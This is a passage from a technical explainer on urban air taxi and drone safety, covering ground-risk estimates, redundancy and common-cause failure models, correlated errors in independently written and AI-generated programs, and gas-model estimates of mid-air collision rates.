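The 80% figure for shelter may be too pessimistic. For the Reaper, a large military drone, Lum and Waggoner assume that 10% of people are outdoors and that a crash into a house kills a quarter of those inside. Under those assumptions, shelter would fail to protect about a third of the city's residents, and expected deaths would drop to 0.8 a year. For small drones, SORA lowers the ground risk by one class, roughly a factor of ten, if the drone is unlikely to break through the roof of a house and most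 people below are indoors.

### Published estimates of ground risk

Lum and Waggoner applied their model to three operations. The table leaves out deaths from collisions, which they calculated separately.

| Operation | Assumed failures per flight hour | Expected crashes | People per km² | Expected deaths on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Reapers always aloft on the Arizona border | 1.5 × 10^-4 | 4 a year | 2.6 | 1 in 75 years |
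| Four 40-pound drones watching for wildfires in Washington state | 10^-3 | 17 a season | 5 to 8 | 1 in 384 seasons |
| Four 25-pound drones patrolling Seattle and its waters | 10^-3 | 35 a year | about 1,070 on land | 2.3 a year |

The Reapers would kill someone about once in 300 crashes because the land below is nearly empty. Lum and Waggoner left out the three largest border towns because they assumed the drones would rarely fly over them. The Seattle drones are far lighter, but by the published figures they would kill someone about once in 15 crashes.

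The Seattle figure is probably too high. Lum and Waggoner's formulas reproduce their other two results, but with the stated inputs they give Seattle only about one death a year. Lum and Waggoner seem to have treated densities of people and buildings per square mile as if they were per square kilometer, which inflates the published figure about 2.5 times. The model also errs on the high side by counting every building in the drone's glide path, so a single crash in Seattle hits 1.5 buildings on average. Lum and Waggoner consider their results accurate only to an order of magnitude, and one death a year from four small drones would still be far too many.

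*Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (2022), a study of Seoul, used a lower failure rate, about 30 per million flight hours. It modeled a 1.1 kg drone flying 30 m above a dense commercial district and marked airspace as restricted wherever the risk exceeded 10^-7. If that threshold is in deaths per flight hour, airspace is restricted where more than about one failure in 300 would kill someone. A fleet exactly at the limit, flying as many hours as the example city's air taxis, would then kill one person every two years on average.

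These studies assumed between 3 × 10^-5 and 10^-3 failures per flight hour, 30 to 1,000 times the crash rate of 10^-6 used for the city. At the Seoul study's rate, the city would have 154 crashes a year. The figures come from small or military drones, so they can't be used to predict how often air taxis will crash, but they suggest that 10^-6 is a demanding target rather than a cautious starting point.

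### Crowded places, landings and new vehicles

The calculation for the city assumes that people and flights are spread evenly, but in practice air taxis go where people are. If 800,000 of the two million residents live in a center of 40 km² and the air taxis spend half their time above it, the number of crashes stays at 5.1 a year, but expected deaths rise from two to nearly five. Individual risk is 6.4 × 10^-6 in the center, more than six times the Dutch limit, and 7 × 10^-7 elsewhere, which is within the limit.

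An average density, weighted by the time spent over each place, would give the right number of expected deaths but hide the higher risk in the center. SORA classifies a flight by its most crowded segment. A drone up to 3 m across with a top speed of 35 m/s is in ground risk class 5 over fewer than 500 people per square kilometer, and in class 6 over 500 to 5,000. If even a short part of its route crosses the denser area, class 6 applies to the whole flight. This rule overstates the expected deaths but protects people in the crowded part.

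People also move around during the day. A ground-risk model from the University of Southampton, *Model functionality RO* (2024), uses traffic counts to estimate the number of people on each stretch of road, and its estimates for the same roads differ greatly by hour. EASA's population maps give a single value for each area, though later releases may vary by time. A map of where people sleep would be a poor guide to the ground risk from air taxis that fly mainly by day, when offices and shopping streets are full.

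The risk per hour isn't constant during a flight either. Lum and Waggoner report that most drone mishaps happen en route, but that the rate per hour is much higher during landing. They leave take-off and landing out of the failure rate when these happen in a restricted area away from people. City operators usually can't do that, because landing places need to be close to people to be useful. Delivery drones also come down near homes, where there are power lines like the one in Michigan. The FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, are looking into the Michigan crash, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*. Birds are another danger, since 80% of bird strikes occur below 1,000 feet, according to figures cited by Lum and Waggoner, and drones and air taxis spend most of their flights at roughly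 that height.

A crash rate per flight hour therefore holds only for a particular length of trip. Suppose half of the city's 5.1 yearly crashes happen during take-off or landing. If flights become half as long while the total flight hours stay the same, take-offs and landings double, and the expected number of crashes rises to 7.7 a year.

New types of vehicle tend to be less reliable. Lum and Waggoner describe an Air Force study of the Predator, an earlier military drone, in which equipment failures were the main problem for the first several years. Engineers fixed many of them, and human error then became the main problem. After the Air Force changed its training, the mishap rate fell steadily. Makers of autonomous vehicles can expect a similar period of early equipment faults, but their vehicles have no pilots to retrain, so much of the later improvement would have to come from software.

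When a fleet contains several types, λT is the sum of each type's crash rate times its flight hours, and the probability of at least one crash follows from that sum as before. If a new type flies 10% of the city's hours and crashes ten times as often as the rest, which stay at 10^-6, the expected number of crashes rises from 5.1 to 9.7 a year, and the new type accounts for more than half of them. In a growing city that keeps adding new models, the overall crash rate could stay elevated for years, even though each model becomes safer with age.

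## Redundancy inside each vehicle

To meet its limit of one expected death a year on the ground, the example city needs air taxis that crash less than about once every two million flight hours. A single motor, battery or flight computer may fail far more often than that. Designers therefore install duplicates so that a vehicle can lose one and still land safely.

### Series systems, parallel systems and voting

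A series system needs all of its parts. If part i fails during a flight with probability p_i, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

When a system needs all its parts to work and each part's failure probability p_i is small, the system's failure probability is close to the sum of the p_i. For example, if ten parts each fail in one flight out of 100,000, the system fails in about one flight out of 10,000.

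A parallel system needs only one of its parts, so it fails with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n. If either of two batteries can power the vehicle alone and each fails in one flight out of 10,000, the vehicle loses both in one flight out of 100 million.

Flight computers are harder to duplicate because a faulty computer may keep running and give wrong commands. When two computers disagree, the vehicle can't tell which one is wrong. With three, it can follow the majority. Two-out-of-three voting fails when at least two computers fail:

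3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

Suppose each computer fails with probability 10^-4 in a one-hour flight. If an air taxi has three computers that vote, the probability that a majority of them fail is about 3 × 10^-8. If every flight in the example city lasts an hour, a fleet with one computer per air taxi would have 511 computer failures a year. With three per air taxi, one of the air taxis would lose a majority of its computers about once every six and a half years.

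The same logic applies to spare rotors. An air taxi with eight rotors that can fly on any seven crashes only if it loses at least two. If each rotor fails once per 100,000 flight hours, the probability of losing two in the same hour is 28 × (10^-5)², or 2.8 × 10^-9, because eight rotors form 28 pairs. If the air taxi needed all eight, the probability of losing one would be 8 × 10^-5. The city's fleet would then have 409 crashes a year instead of one in 70 years. If each battery pack fails with probability p, a vehicle that has four packs and can fly on three fails with probability of about 6p².

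### Detecting the fault and switching over

These formulas assume that failures are independent, that the remaining parts can carry the load, that the vehicle notices the fault, and that the voter or switch works. When one of eight rotors stops, the other seven must be undamaged, produce one-seventh more thrust each, and keep the vehicle balanced. If one rotor failure in 100 throws a blade into a second rotor, the probability of losing two rises to about 8 × 10^-7 per flight hour, or four crashes a year in the city.

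A voter is in series with its computers, so its failure probability adds to theirs. A voter that fails once in ten million flights would cause most of the failures in the three-computer system.

Hidden faults can also cancel much of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose a spare unit fails silently at a rate of 10^-4 per flight hour, and mechanics test it every 100 hours. On average, the spare is broken 0.5% of the time. If the main unit fails at the same rate, the vehicle loses both with probability 5 × 10^-7 per hour, compared with about 10^-8 if it checks the spare before every one-hour flight.

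Detection matters most when the spare is a different kind of controller. In the arrangement that engineers call Simplex, a complex controller flies the vehicle while a monitor watches for unsafe behavior. When the monitor finds some, a simpler controller takes over. The backup may only be able to hold the vehicle steady and land it, but engineers can analyze it far more thoroughly than the controller it replaces. The pair fails with probability

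p_c × [(1 − c) + c(s + p_b)]

where p_c is the probability that the complex controller fails, c the probability that the monitor catches the failure in time, s the probability that the switch fails, and p_b the probability that the backup fails. The formula treats switch and backup failures as rare.

With p_c = 10^-4, c = 99%, s = 10^-4 and p_b = 10^-3, the result is 1.1 × 10^-6. Making the backup 100 times more reliable lowers this by only about a tenth, while raising detection to 99.9% lowers it to 2.1 × 10^-7. A more sensitive monitor may also raise more false alarms, each of which switches a healthy vehicle to the weaker controller. If there is one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours and the backup fails once in 1,000 uses, this adds 10^-6 per hour.

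A backup protects only the functions that its monitor covers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyzes self-driving software in which lane detection and obstacle detection are separate functions. A safety layer that checks for obstacles leaves the risk from faulty lane detection unchanged. Similarly, a backup that keeps an air taxi level may do nothing to correct a wrong position.

### The beta-factor model

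A common-cause failure is one event that disables several units which were counted as independent. The beta-factor model includes such events by splitting each unit's failure probability p in two. A fraction β of failures hits all the units together, and the rest are independent. Three voting computers then fail with a probability of about

3[(1 − β)p]² + βp

If p is 10^-4 and β is 1%, the independent term is 2.9 × 10^-8 and the shared term is 10^-6. The total is about 35 times higher than with independent failures. A fourth computer could let the vehicle survive two independent failures, but it would leave the shared term as it was:

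| Share of failures that hit all computers (β) | Failure probability per flight, three computers | Failure probability per flight, four computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^-8 | 4 × 10^-12 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 1.0 × 10^-7 |
| 1% | 1.03 × 10^-6 | 1.00 × 10^-6 |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |

However many copies a designer installs, they can reduce the chance of failure by at most a factor of 1/β compared with a single unit. If β is 1%, then about five times a year an air taxi somewhere in the city would lose all its computers. If each loss causes a crash, that is twice as many crashes as the city's limit on deaths allows, before counting rotor failures, battery fires or collisions.

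The value of β depends on what the units share, such as a power supply, a cooling duct or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on all three. Weather can also be a common cause. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car that responds to a steering failure by braking to a stop. On an icy road, the ice that disrupted the steering also makes braking less effective. For software errors, β is close to 1 if the computers run the same program, because they all produce the same wrong output from the same input.

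### Programs written by separate teams

One proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the vehicle follows the majority result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and told them not to discuss their work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't filter out common faults. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program.

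Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog.

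About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ in borderline cases. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, so programmers attending the same class can't explain the shared failures.

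The experiment started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had worked casually, that the problem was small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA experiment with six versions of a program, only one of the 82 faults found before acceptance had appeared in two versions.

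Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA group had not tested for this statistically. They also argued that the UCLA group's 64-page specification dictated so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part in a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

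Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence, but their data show that voting helped. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for three programs voting together, about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 0.000001. In the beta-factor model, the measured rates correspond to a β of about 6%.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. In a million cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many had made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Voting among three programs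 cut the average only from 387 to 131 failures per million. It reduced the worst case more, since one program failed 10,469 times but no group of three failed more than 419 times.

Voting among programs works somewhat better when they come from different AI models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs from the same model gave 27% of the reliability gain expected if they failed independently, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. Failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, which is a problem for aircraft because they need redundancy most in unusual conditions. The strongest single model was also more reliable than any combination, so a designer may do better with one excellent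 program than with a vote that includes weaker ones.

### Whether neural networks make the same errors

Pilotless vehicles also depend on neural networks in flight, for example to recognize obstacles. Nagao and Machida (2026) tested several networks on driving simulator images in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. A detector from the widely used YOLO family got 19% of objects wrong, including missed objects and false detections. A newer YOLO model with a similar design shared most of these errors, and both models were wrong on about 15% of objects. When the first model was instead paired with a detector of a different design, both were wrong on about 8%.

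Using different models worked better than adding cameras. Five models were all wrong on the same 4% of objects, whereas one model given images from five cameras was wrong in every view on 10%. The cameras were at most 60 cm from the center one, so they captured nearly the same scene. Voting can't correct an error that occurs in every model or view, and it can also discard correct detections. A majority vote among the five camera views scored well below the center camera alone.

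The effect of correlation can be calculated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the probability that two models are both wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both models have the same small error rate p, the result is about p² + ρp, so ρ has nearly the same effect as β. Across 15 language models that judged whether statements were true, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by another method it rose slightly. The models' own error rates mattered as much as their correlation. With a ρ of 0.26, a second flight computer would cut the failure rate only about fourfold, although correlations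 measured on language tasks may not apply to rare failures in flight.

Agents that carry out longer tasks can fail in even more similar ways. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents built on the same model failed on 39% and 37% of missions. They both failed on 36% of missions, compared with about 15% if their failures had been independent. Failures overlapped less between models from different vendors, but were still far from independent.

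It is unclear whether better models will have more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinct failures. The first study measured wrong answers to questions, and the second measured failed code tests. A designer would have to measure how often the vehicle's own networks fail together in the conditions it will fly in.

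Using different types of sensor can remove some shared causes of failure. For example, radar still measures distance when sunlight blinds a camera. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software can freeze or delay sensor data before the vehicle combines it, and that poor calibration can misalign the sensors while each one still appears to work. Either problem can cause a system to fail even if it has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

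### Rules on single failures and common causes

Airliners must be designed so that no single failure is catastrophic, and air taxi rules adapt this requirement to electric aircraft. The FAA's *AC 21.17-4*, guidance from July 2025 on certifying powered-lift aircraft, says that no single failure in the thrust controls may prevent continued safe flight and landing, and that the failure of any one power supply must not cut off essential equipment. It also says that parts of the energy system must be independent enough that losing one does not cause an unacceptable loss of power.

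The FAA's criteria also cover events that could affect every redundant copy of a system at once. Lightning and strong radio fields must not disable functions that the aircraft needs to keep flying, and the aircraft must be able to land safely after hitting a 1 kg bird. The criteria are written for aircraft with a flight crew, so a pilotless air taxi would have to automate the crew's tasks.

European rules apply the same principle to air taxis over cities. *Guidance for Common mode analysis for lift* (2025), from the aviation standards body EUROCAE, explains how to examine the lift and thrust system for common causes of failure. These include errors that several units share and cascading failures, in which one fault sets off the next. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that eight motors fail independently without checking for such causes.

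EASA expects air taxis to have a firewall around each battery system and a way to disconnect the battery quickly from the main circuit. It also expects a barrier or air gap around each lift unit, so that a fire in one motor can't spread to the structure or flight controls. A fire in one of these zones must not prevent the air taxi from landing safely.

### Reducing the failure rate by ten or a hundred times

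A designer who starts with three computers and a β of 1% has several options. The table assumes the backup controller has the same monitor, switch and failure probabilities as in the earlier example.

| Change | Failure probability per flight | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 × 10^-6 | |
| Add a fourth computer | 1.00 × 10^-6 | 3% |
| Cut β to 0.1% | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 8 times |
| Make each computer ten times more reliable | 1.0 × 10^-7 | 10 times |
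| Do both | 1.0 × 10^-8 | 100 times |
| Add a backup that shares no causes with the computers | 1.1 × 10^-8 | 90 times |
| Add a backup that 10% of the same events also disable | 1.1 × 10^-7 | 9 times |

More reliable computers require better parts and more testing, but they add little weight. They also reduce both shared and independent failures if β stays the same.

Reducing β requires separate power supplies, wiring and cooling, which add weight and connections that can fail. Using different software adds no weight, but the manufacturer has to write and maintain two or three programs. Correct programs can also disagree because they round numbers differently. Knight and Leveson report that two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and that the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for too long. The airliner could still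 land safely without that system. A pilotless air taxi can't disconnect its flight controls unless something else can fly it.

A dissimilar backup can provide almost all of the hundredfold reduction, but only if it has its own sensors and power and shares little software with the main computers. It also requires a monitor and a switch, and it introduces false alarms. It is still probably the best choice for a designer who can't make the main controller simple, because it is the only option in the table that can rescue the vehicle after all three computers fail. A designer who needs only a tenfold reduction should probably improve the computers first.

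Extra rotors and batteries make more sense than extra computers, as long as a fire or flying debris from one can't damage the next. If a vehicle has four battery packs and must be able to fly on any three, it carries a third more capacity than it needs. With eight packs, any seven of which must be enough, it carries only a seventh more, but twice as many packs can catch fire and twice as many disconnects can open by mistake. More rotors also mean more frequent partial failures. If each rotor fails once per 100,000 hours, the city's fleet would have about 409 rotor failures a year with eight rotors per air taxi and 818 with sixteen. Nearly all of the affected vehicles would land safely, but many would have to leave their planned routes to do so.

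## Why collisions grow with the square of the traffic

Redundancy makes a vehicle less likely to fall out of the sky, but it doesn't keep other vehicles out of its way. Collisions happen between pairs of vehicles, and N vehicles form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The example city's 1,000 air taxis form 499,500 pairs. With 2,000 aloft, there would be 1,999,000, about four times as many.

A conflict among several vehicles can be counted as a set of conflicts between pairs. For example, a conflict among four aircraft breaks down into at most six conflicts between two (Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2018, *Three-Dimensional Conflict Count Models for Unstructured and Layered Airspace Designs*). The expected number of conflicts is therefore the number of pairs times the average probability that a pair is in conflict, and the same holds for collisions. Adding vehicles to a fixed volume of airspace doesn't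 change the probability for any one pair, so the total grows with the number of pairs.

### Treating aircraft like gas molecules

The collision probability for one pair comes from a model in the physics of gases, where molecules move at random and collide. Researchers first applied this model to air traffic across the North Atlantic. Endoh (1982), in *Aircraft collision models*, extended it to more general traffic and represented each aircraft as an upright cylinder.

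Suppose every vehicle is a cylinder of width w and height h. Two vehicles touch when their centers are less than w apart horizontally and less than h apart vertically. Seen from the front, a moving vehicle is at the center of a rectangle 2w wide and 2h high, and it will hit any other vehicle whose center lies within that rectangle. The area of this rectangle is the collision cross-section, σ = 4wh.

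Now freeze all the other vehicles in place. In one hour, a vehicle moving at speed v sweeps its rectangle through a volume σv. If there are ρ vehicles per unit of volume, the swept space contains ρσv of them on average, and the vehicle hits each one. When the others move too, their speed relative to the vehicle replaces v:

collision rate per vehicle = ρ × σ × mean relative speed

If two vehicles both fly at speed V and their headings differ by an angle θ, their relative speed is 2V sin(θ/2). It is zero if they fly in the same direction and 2V if they meet head-on. The average over all directions is 4V/π, or about 1.27V.

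Multiplying the rate per vehicle by N counts every collision twice, once for each vehicle involved, so the total for the city is half of that. In a fixed volume B, the density is N/B, which gives

total collision rate = N² × σ × mean relative speed ÷ 2B

The rate per vehicle grows in proportion to the traffic, and the total grows with its square.

The formula assumes that vehicles are spread at random through the airspace, fly level in random directions, and do not avoid each other. The last assumption is deliberate, because the model is meant to give the number of collisions that planning and avoidance have to prevent.

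### The example city with nobody avoiding anybody

Suppose the city's air taxis are 12 m wide and 3 m high and fly at 40 m/s. The cross-section is 24 × 6 = 144 m², and the mean relative speed is 51 m/s, so each air taxi sweeps through 0.026 cubic kilometers in an hour. At 8.3 vehicles per cubic kilometer, each would have about 0.22 collisions an hour, or one every four and a half hours. The city would have about 110 collisions an hour, which would destroy more than a fifth of the air taxis aloft.

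Smaller vehicles have a smaller collision cross-section. For two parcel drones, each 2 m wide and half a meter high, it is 4 m², so at the same density and speed they would collide 36 times less often.

SORA's limit for drones meeting crewed aircraft where pilots look out for each other is 10^-7 collisions per flight hour. Applying the same limit here would require the city to prevent all but one in 2.2 million of its collisions, leaving about one every four years. The table shows how this requirement changes with traffic, first if the limit applies to each vehicle's flight hours and then if it applies to the whole city.

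| Air taxis aloft | Collisions per vehicle per hour | Collisions in the city per hour | Reduction needed for 10^-7 per vehicle | Reduction needed for one collision in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.11 | 27 | 1.1 million times | 0.55 million times |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 110 | 2.2 million times | 2.2 million times |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 440 | 4.4 million times | 8.8 million times |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 11,000 | 22 million times | 220 million times |

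Each collision brings down two air taxis, and by the earlier estimate each falling taxi kills an average of 0.4 people on the ground. One collision every four years would therefore cause about 0.2 deaths a year, a fifth of what the city allows. If traffic doubled and the protections remained just as effective, collisions would quadruple and cause about 0.8 deaths a year, leaving only 0.2 for all other crashes.

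As traffic grows, collisions eventually destroy more air taxis than single-vehicle crashes do. If avoidance cuts collisions by a factor of 2.2 million, then with 1,000 air taxis aloft, collisions destroy about 0.5 a year, while single-vehicle crashes at a rate of 10^-6 destroy 5.1. With 10,000 aloft, each cause would destroy 51 a year. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that avoidance works as well in crowded airspace as in empty airspace.

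Endoh's cylinders can also represent the space a vehicle must keep clear around it, in which case the model counts losses of separation. If the city required a separation of 150 m horizontally and 30 m vertically, each air taxi would lose separation 27 times an hour without intervention. Most of these encounters would not lead to a collision, but a traffic system would have to deal with all of them.

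### Checking the model against simulations and accident records

The gas model is accurate when traffic meets its assumptions. *Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models* (Sunil, Þórðarson and colleagues, 2018) compared the model's predictions with simulations of airliners flying direct routes at up to three times the highest density recorded over the Netherlands in 2017. The model was 97.6% accurate when the aircraft had random positions, headings and altitudes.

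Sunil and colleagues then broke the model's assumptions one at a time. Mixing fast and slow aircraft made almost no difference as long as the average speed stayed the same. When most aircraft flew in similar directions, there were about 20% fewer conflicts than the model predicted, because relative speeds were lower. When aircraft crowded into popular altitudes, the number of conflicts rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2. The model also predicted too few conflicts when aircraft were crowded horizontally. In each case, they could restore the model's accuracy by using the actual distribution of traffic.

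Accident records are a harder test of the gas model. Lum and Waggoner applied it to small aircraft in the United States, assuming that flights were spread evenly over the whole country and around the clock. They predicted 40.6 collisions a year for 1969 to 1978, when 28.7 a year occurred, and 45.0 for 1995 to 2005, when 23.6 occurred. They concluded that pilots had avoided about 14% of imminent collisions in the first period and 28% in the second.

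But their formula counts each pair twice and assumes that all aircraft meet head-on. Correcting both lowers the predictions to about 13 and 14 collisions a year. The actual numbers were 2.2 and 1.6 times as high, even though the model assumes that pilots never look out and real pilots surely avoided some collisions. The most likely explanation is that small aircraft gather around airports and fly mostly by day, which raises the risk by more than pilots' lookout reduces it. The inputs are rough, though. For the first period, Lum and Waggoner represented the average aircraft by doubling the speed and frontal area of a small two-seater.

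### Sparse traffic over Denmark and Italy

Risk is far lower where a drone rarely meets other aircraft. In *Probability of Low-Altitude Midair Collision Between General Aviation and Unmanned Aircraft*, a 2019 paper, la Cour-Harbo and Schiøler estimate how often a drone flying below 100 m in Denmark would hit a light aircraft, helicopter, glider or balloon. They multiply the rate at which the two would cross the same point on the map by the probability that they would be at the same height and the probability that the crewed aircraft would be flying that low. For a small drone without any avoidance, the result is about 10^-6 collisions per flight hour.

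The example city's rate of 0.22 is about 220,000 times higher, and nearly all of the difference comes from density. In the Danish inputs, an average of only 0.13 crewed aircraft are below 100 m over the whole country at any moment.

La Cour-Harbo and Schiøler predicted the Danish figure without any record of actual collisions to compare it with. Two aviation inspectors estimated how many hours each type of aircraft flies and how often it flies low, and nobody reviewed their estimates. Most of the predicted collisions are with balloons, which are 60 m wide and 64 m high in the model. *Air Risk Maps for Unmanned Aircraft in Urban Environments* (Milano, Primatesta and Guglieri, 2022) uses 19 m and 25 m. The Danish dimensions look like feet entered as meters. With the smaller balloon, the Danish formula gives about 3 × 10^-7.

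Milano and colleagues used the same model for drones over Italy and added collisions between drones. For a 15.5 kg drone, the collision rate rose from 2.7 × 10^-7 per flight hour in 2019 traffic to 0.012 per flight hour in a scenario labeled as 1,000 times the drone traffic. That scenario also multiplies each drone's yearly hours by about 100, so the total flying time is about 100,000 times as high, with some 3.3 million drones over Italy at once. Collisions in that scenario kill over 100 times as many people on the ground as single-vehicle crashes do, while their share of deaths in 2019 traffic was negligible.

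The Danish formula adds the areas of two circles, one for each aircraft. For this purpose, it should use a single circle whose radius is the sum of the two radii. The error is small for a drone and a balloon, but it halves the calculated collision rate for two drones of equal size.

### Rescue helicopters over Zurich

Cities have busier airspace than the Danish countryside, and some of their helicopters have to fly low. In *Assessing Safety for U-space Airspace*, Schweiger, Moreno Solana and colleagues simulated drones and rescue helicopters over 94 square kilometers of Zurich. In the simulation, 48 drones took off each hour and flew between random points at heights of 60 to 150 m. Helicopters followed 32 routes to five hospitals, at an average height of 131 m. The drones kept clear of each other, but drones and helicopters did not try to avoid one another.

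Collisions were too rare to count reliably at this level of traffic, so Schweiger and colleagues simulated much heavier traffic. They recorded 27,028 close encounters, in which a drone and a helicopter came within 100 m horizontally. In 500 of these, the two came within 10 m, which counted as a collision, so about 1.9% of close encounters ended in one. At the expected traffic, there were 1.12 close encounters per helicopter flight hour, which gives 0.021 collisions per hour, about 200,000 times SORA's limit. The helicopters would fly roughly 240 hours a year over this part of Zurich, so they would have about five collisions a year.

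A gas model gave 0.032, which Schweiger and colleagues took as support for their simulation. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two calculations used different inputs whose effects roughly cancel out. The gas model assumed 48 drones in the air at once, while the flight hours in the simulation imply an average of six or seven. But the gas model also counted a collision only when the aircraft came within about 4 m of each other, instead of 10 m.

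### Busy centers and popular altitudes

Average density understates the risk when traffic bunches. Suppose again that half of the example city's air taxis are over its central 40 km² at any time. The center then has five times the average density, and each air taxi there would be in 1.1 collisions an hour without avoidance. The city's total collisions rise from 110 an hour to about 306, although the number of air taxis, and therefore the average density, is the same.

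Vertical bunching can be much worse. The city calculation assumes air taxis are spread evenly through 300 m of height, so most pairs that cross on the map miss each other vertically. If all 1,000 flew at exactly the same height, every such crossing would be a collision, and the collision rate would be 50 times higher, at 11 per vehicle per hour. Holding altitude accurately therefore increases the danger if many vehicles choose the same altitude, but it also makes it possible to separate them by assigning different altitudes to different headings.

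### Corridors and landing sites around Dallas

Operators will probably want fixed corridors, which keep air taxis away from airports and other traffic. Vehicles that follow each other at the same speed in a one-way corridor never meet, which is an advantage the gas model leaves out. But corridors have to cross, and they concentrate the vehicles in a small part of the sky.

Suppose two one-way routes cross at right angles at the same height, and each carries an average of one air taxi a minute, at random times. Two air taxis collide if they reach the crossing within 0.42 seconds of each other. That would happen 0.85 times an hour at this crossing, and 3.4 times an hour if traffic doubled on both routes.

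A NASA simulation shows the effect across a whole network. In *Preliminary Analysis of Separation Standards for Urban Air Mobility*, Lee, Abramson and colleagues modeled 9,986 air taxi flights a day around Dallas and Fort Worth, with at most about 225 in the air at once. In the dense central area, the air taxis followed shared corridors, with parallel tracks 1,500 feet (about 460 m) apart. The air taxis did not maneuver to avoid each other.

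The researchers counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. En route, each air taxi had one with another air taxi about every 50 minutes of flight. Near mid-air collisions with conventional aircraft were roughly a thousand times rarer, because NASA had drawn the corridors to avoid existing routes. The corridors moved most of the risk from encounters with airliners and private planes to encounters among air taxis.

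Lee and colleagues repeated the count with a much smaller zone, 100 feet horizontally and 20 feet vertically. Both dimensions are a fifth of the originals, so the gas model predicts 25 times fewer near misses, or one every 21 hours. In the simulation, one still occurred every four and a half hours, probably because air taxis on the same routes also shared the same altitudes, so reducing the zone's height excluded hardly any of them. Estimating collisions from near misses with the gas model would give a figure several times too low in such a network.

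Landing sites concentrate traffic even more, since every flight begins and ends at one. Near misses within about 840 m of a landing site occurred once every 67 minutes, almost as often as those en route, although the average flight lasted 11 minutes and spent little of that time so close to a site. Arrivals had more near misses than departures. Lee and colleagues had scheduled flights 30 seconds apart at each site, but the schedule didn't control how air taxis from different directions converged nearby. They recommended separate arrival and departure procedures around landing sites, and checks for conflicts between flight plans before take-off.

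## Separating traffic by altitude

Air taxis on crossing routes cannot collide while they fly at different heights. Conventional aviation applies this through the semicircular rule, under which eastbound aircraft cruise at odd thousands of feet and westbound aircraft at even thousands. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have studied a finer version called layered airspace, in which each layer is reserved for vehicles whose headings lie within a certain range. If each range spans 45 degrees, eight layers cover every direction. Vehicles can still fly straight to their destinations.

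Sunil and colleagues in the Delft group exempt climbing and descending aircraft from the rule. Otherwise, an aircraft would have to turn to match the heading range of each layer it passed through and would spiral up to its cruising height. If the airspace has room for more than one set of layers, short flights use the lower set and long flights use the higher one.

### Slower encounters within a layer

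Vehicles cruising in different layers never meet. Those in the same layer fly in similar directions, so they approach each other more slowly. In the gas model, the collision rate is proportional to the mean relative speed, which depends on the range of headings in each layer.

Suppose every vehicle flies at speed V and the headings in a layer spread evenly over an angle α, in radians. As before, two vehicles whose headings differ by x have a relative speed of 2V sin(x/2). Small differences are more common than large ones, because a difference close to α requires one vehicle at each edge of the range. The probability density of x therefore falls in a straight line, reaching zero at x = α:

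(2/α)(1 − x/α)

The mean relative speed is the integral of speed times density:

∫₀^α 2V sin(x/2) × (2/α)(1 − x/α) dx

The integral of sin(x/2) from 0 to α is 2 − 2cos(α/2), and the integral of x sin(x/2) is 4 sin(α/2) − 2α cos(α/2). Multiplying the first by 4V/α and subtracting 4V/α² times the second makes the cosines cancel, which leaves

(8V/α)(1 − (2/α) sin(α/2))

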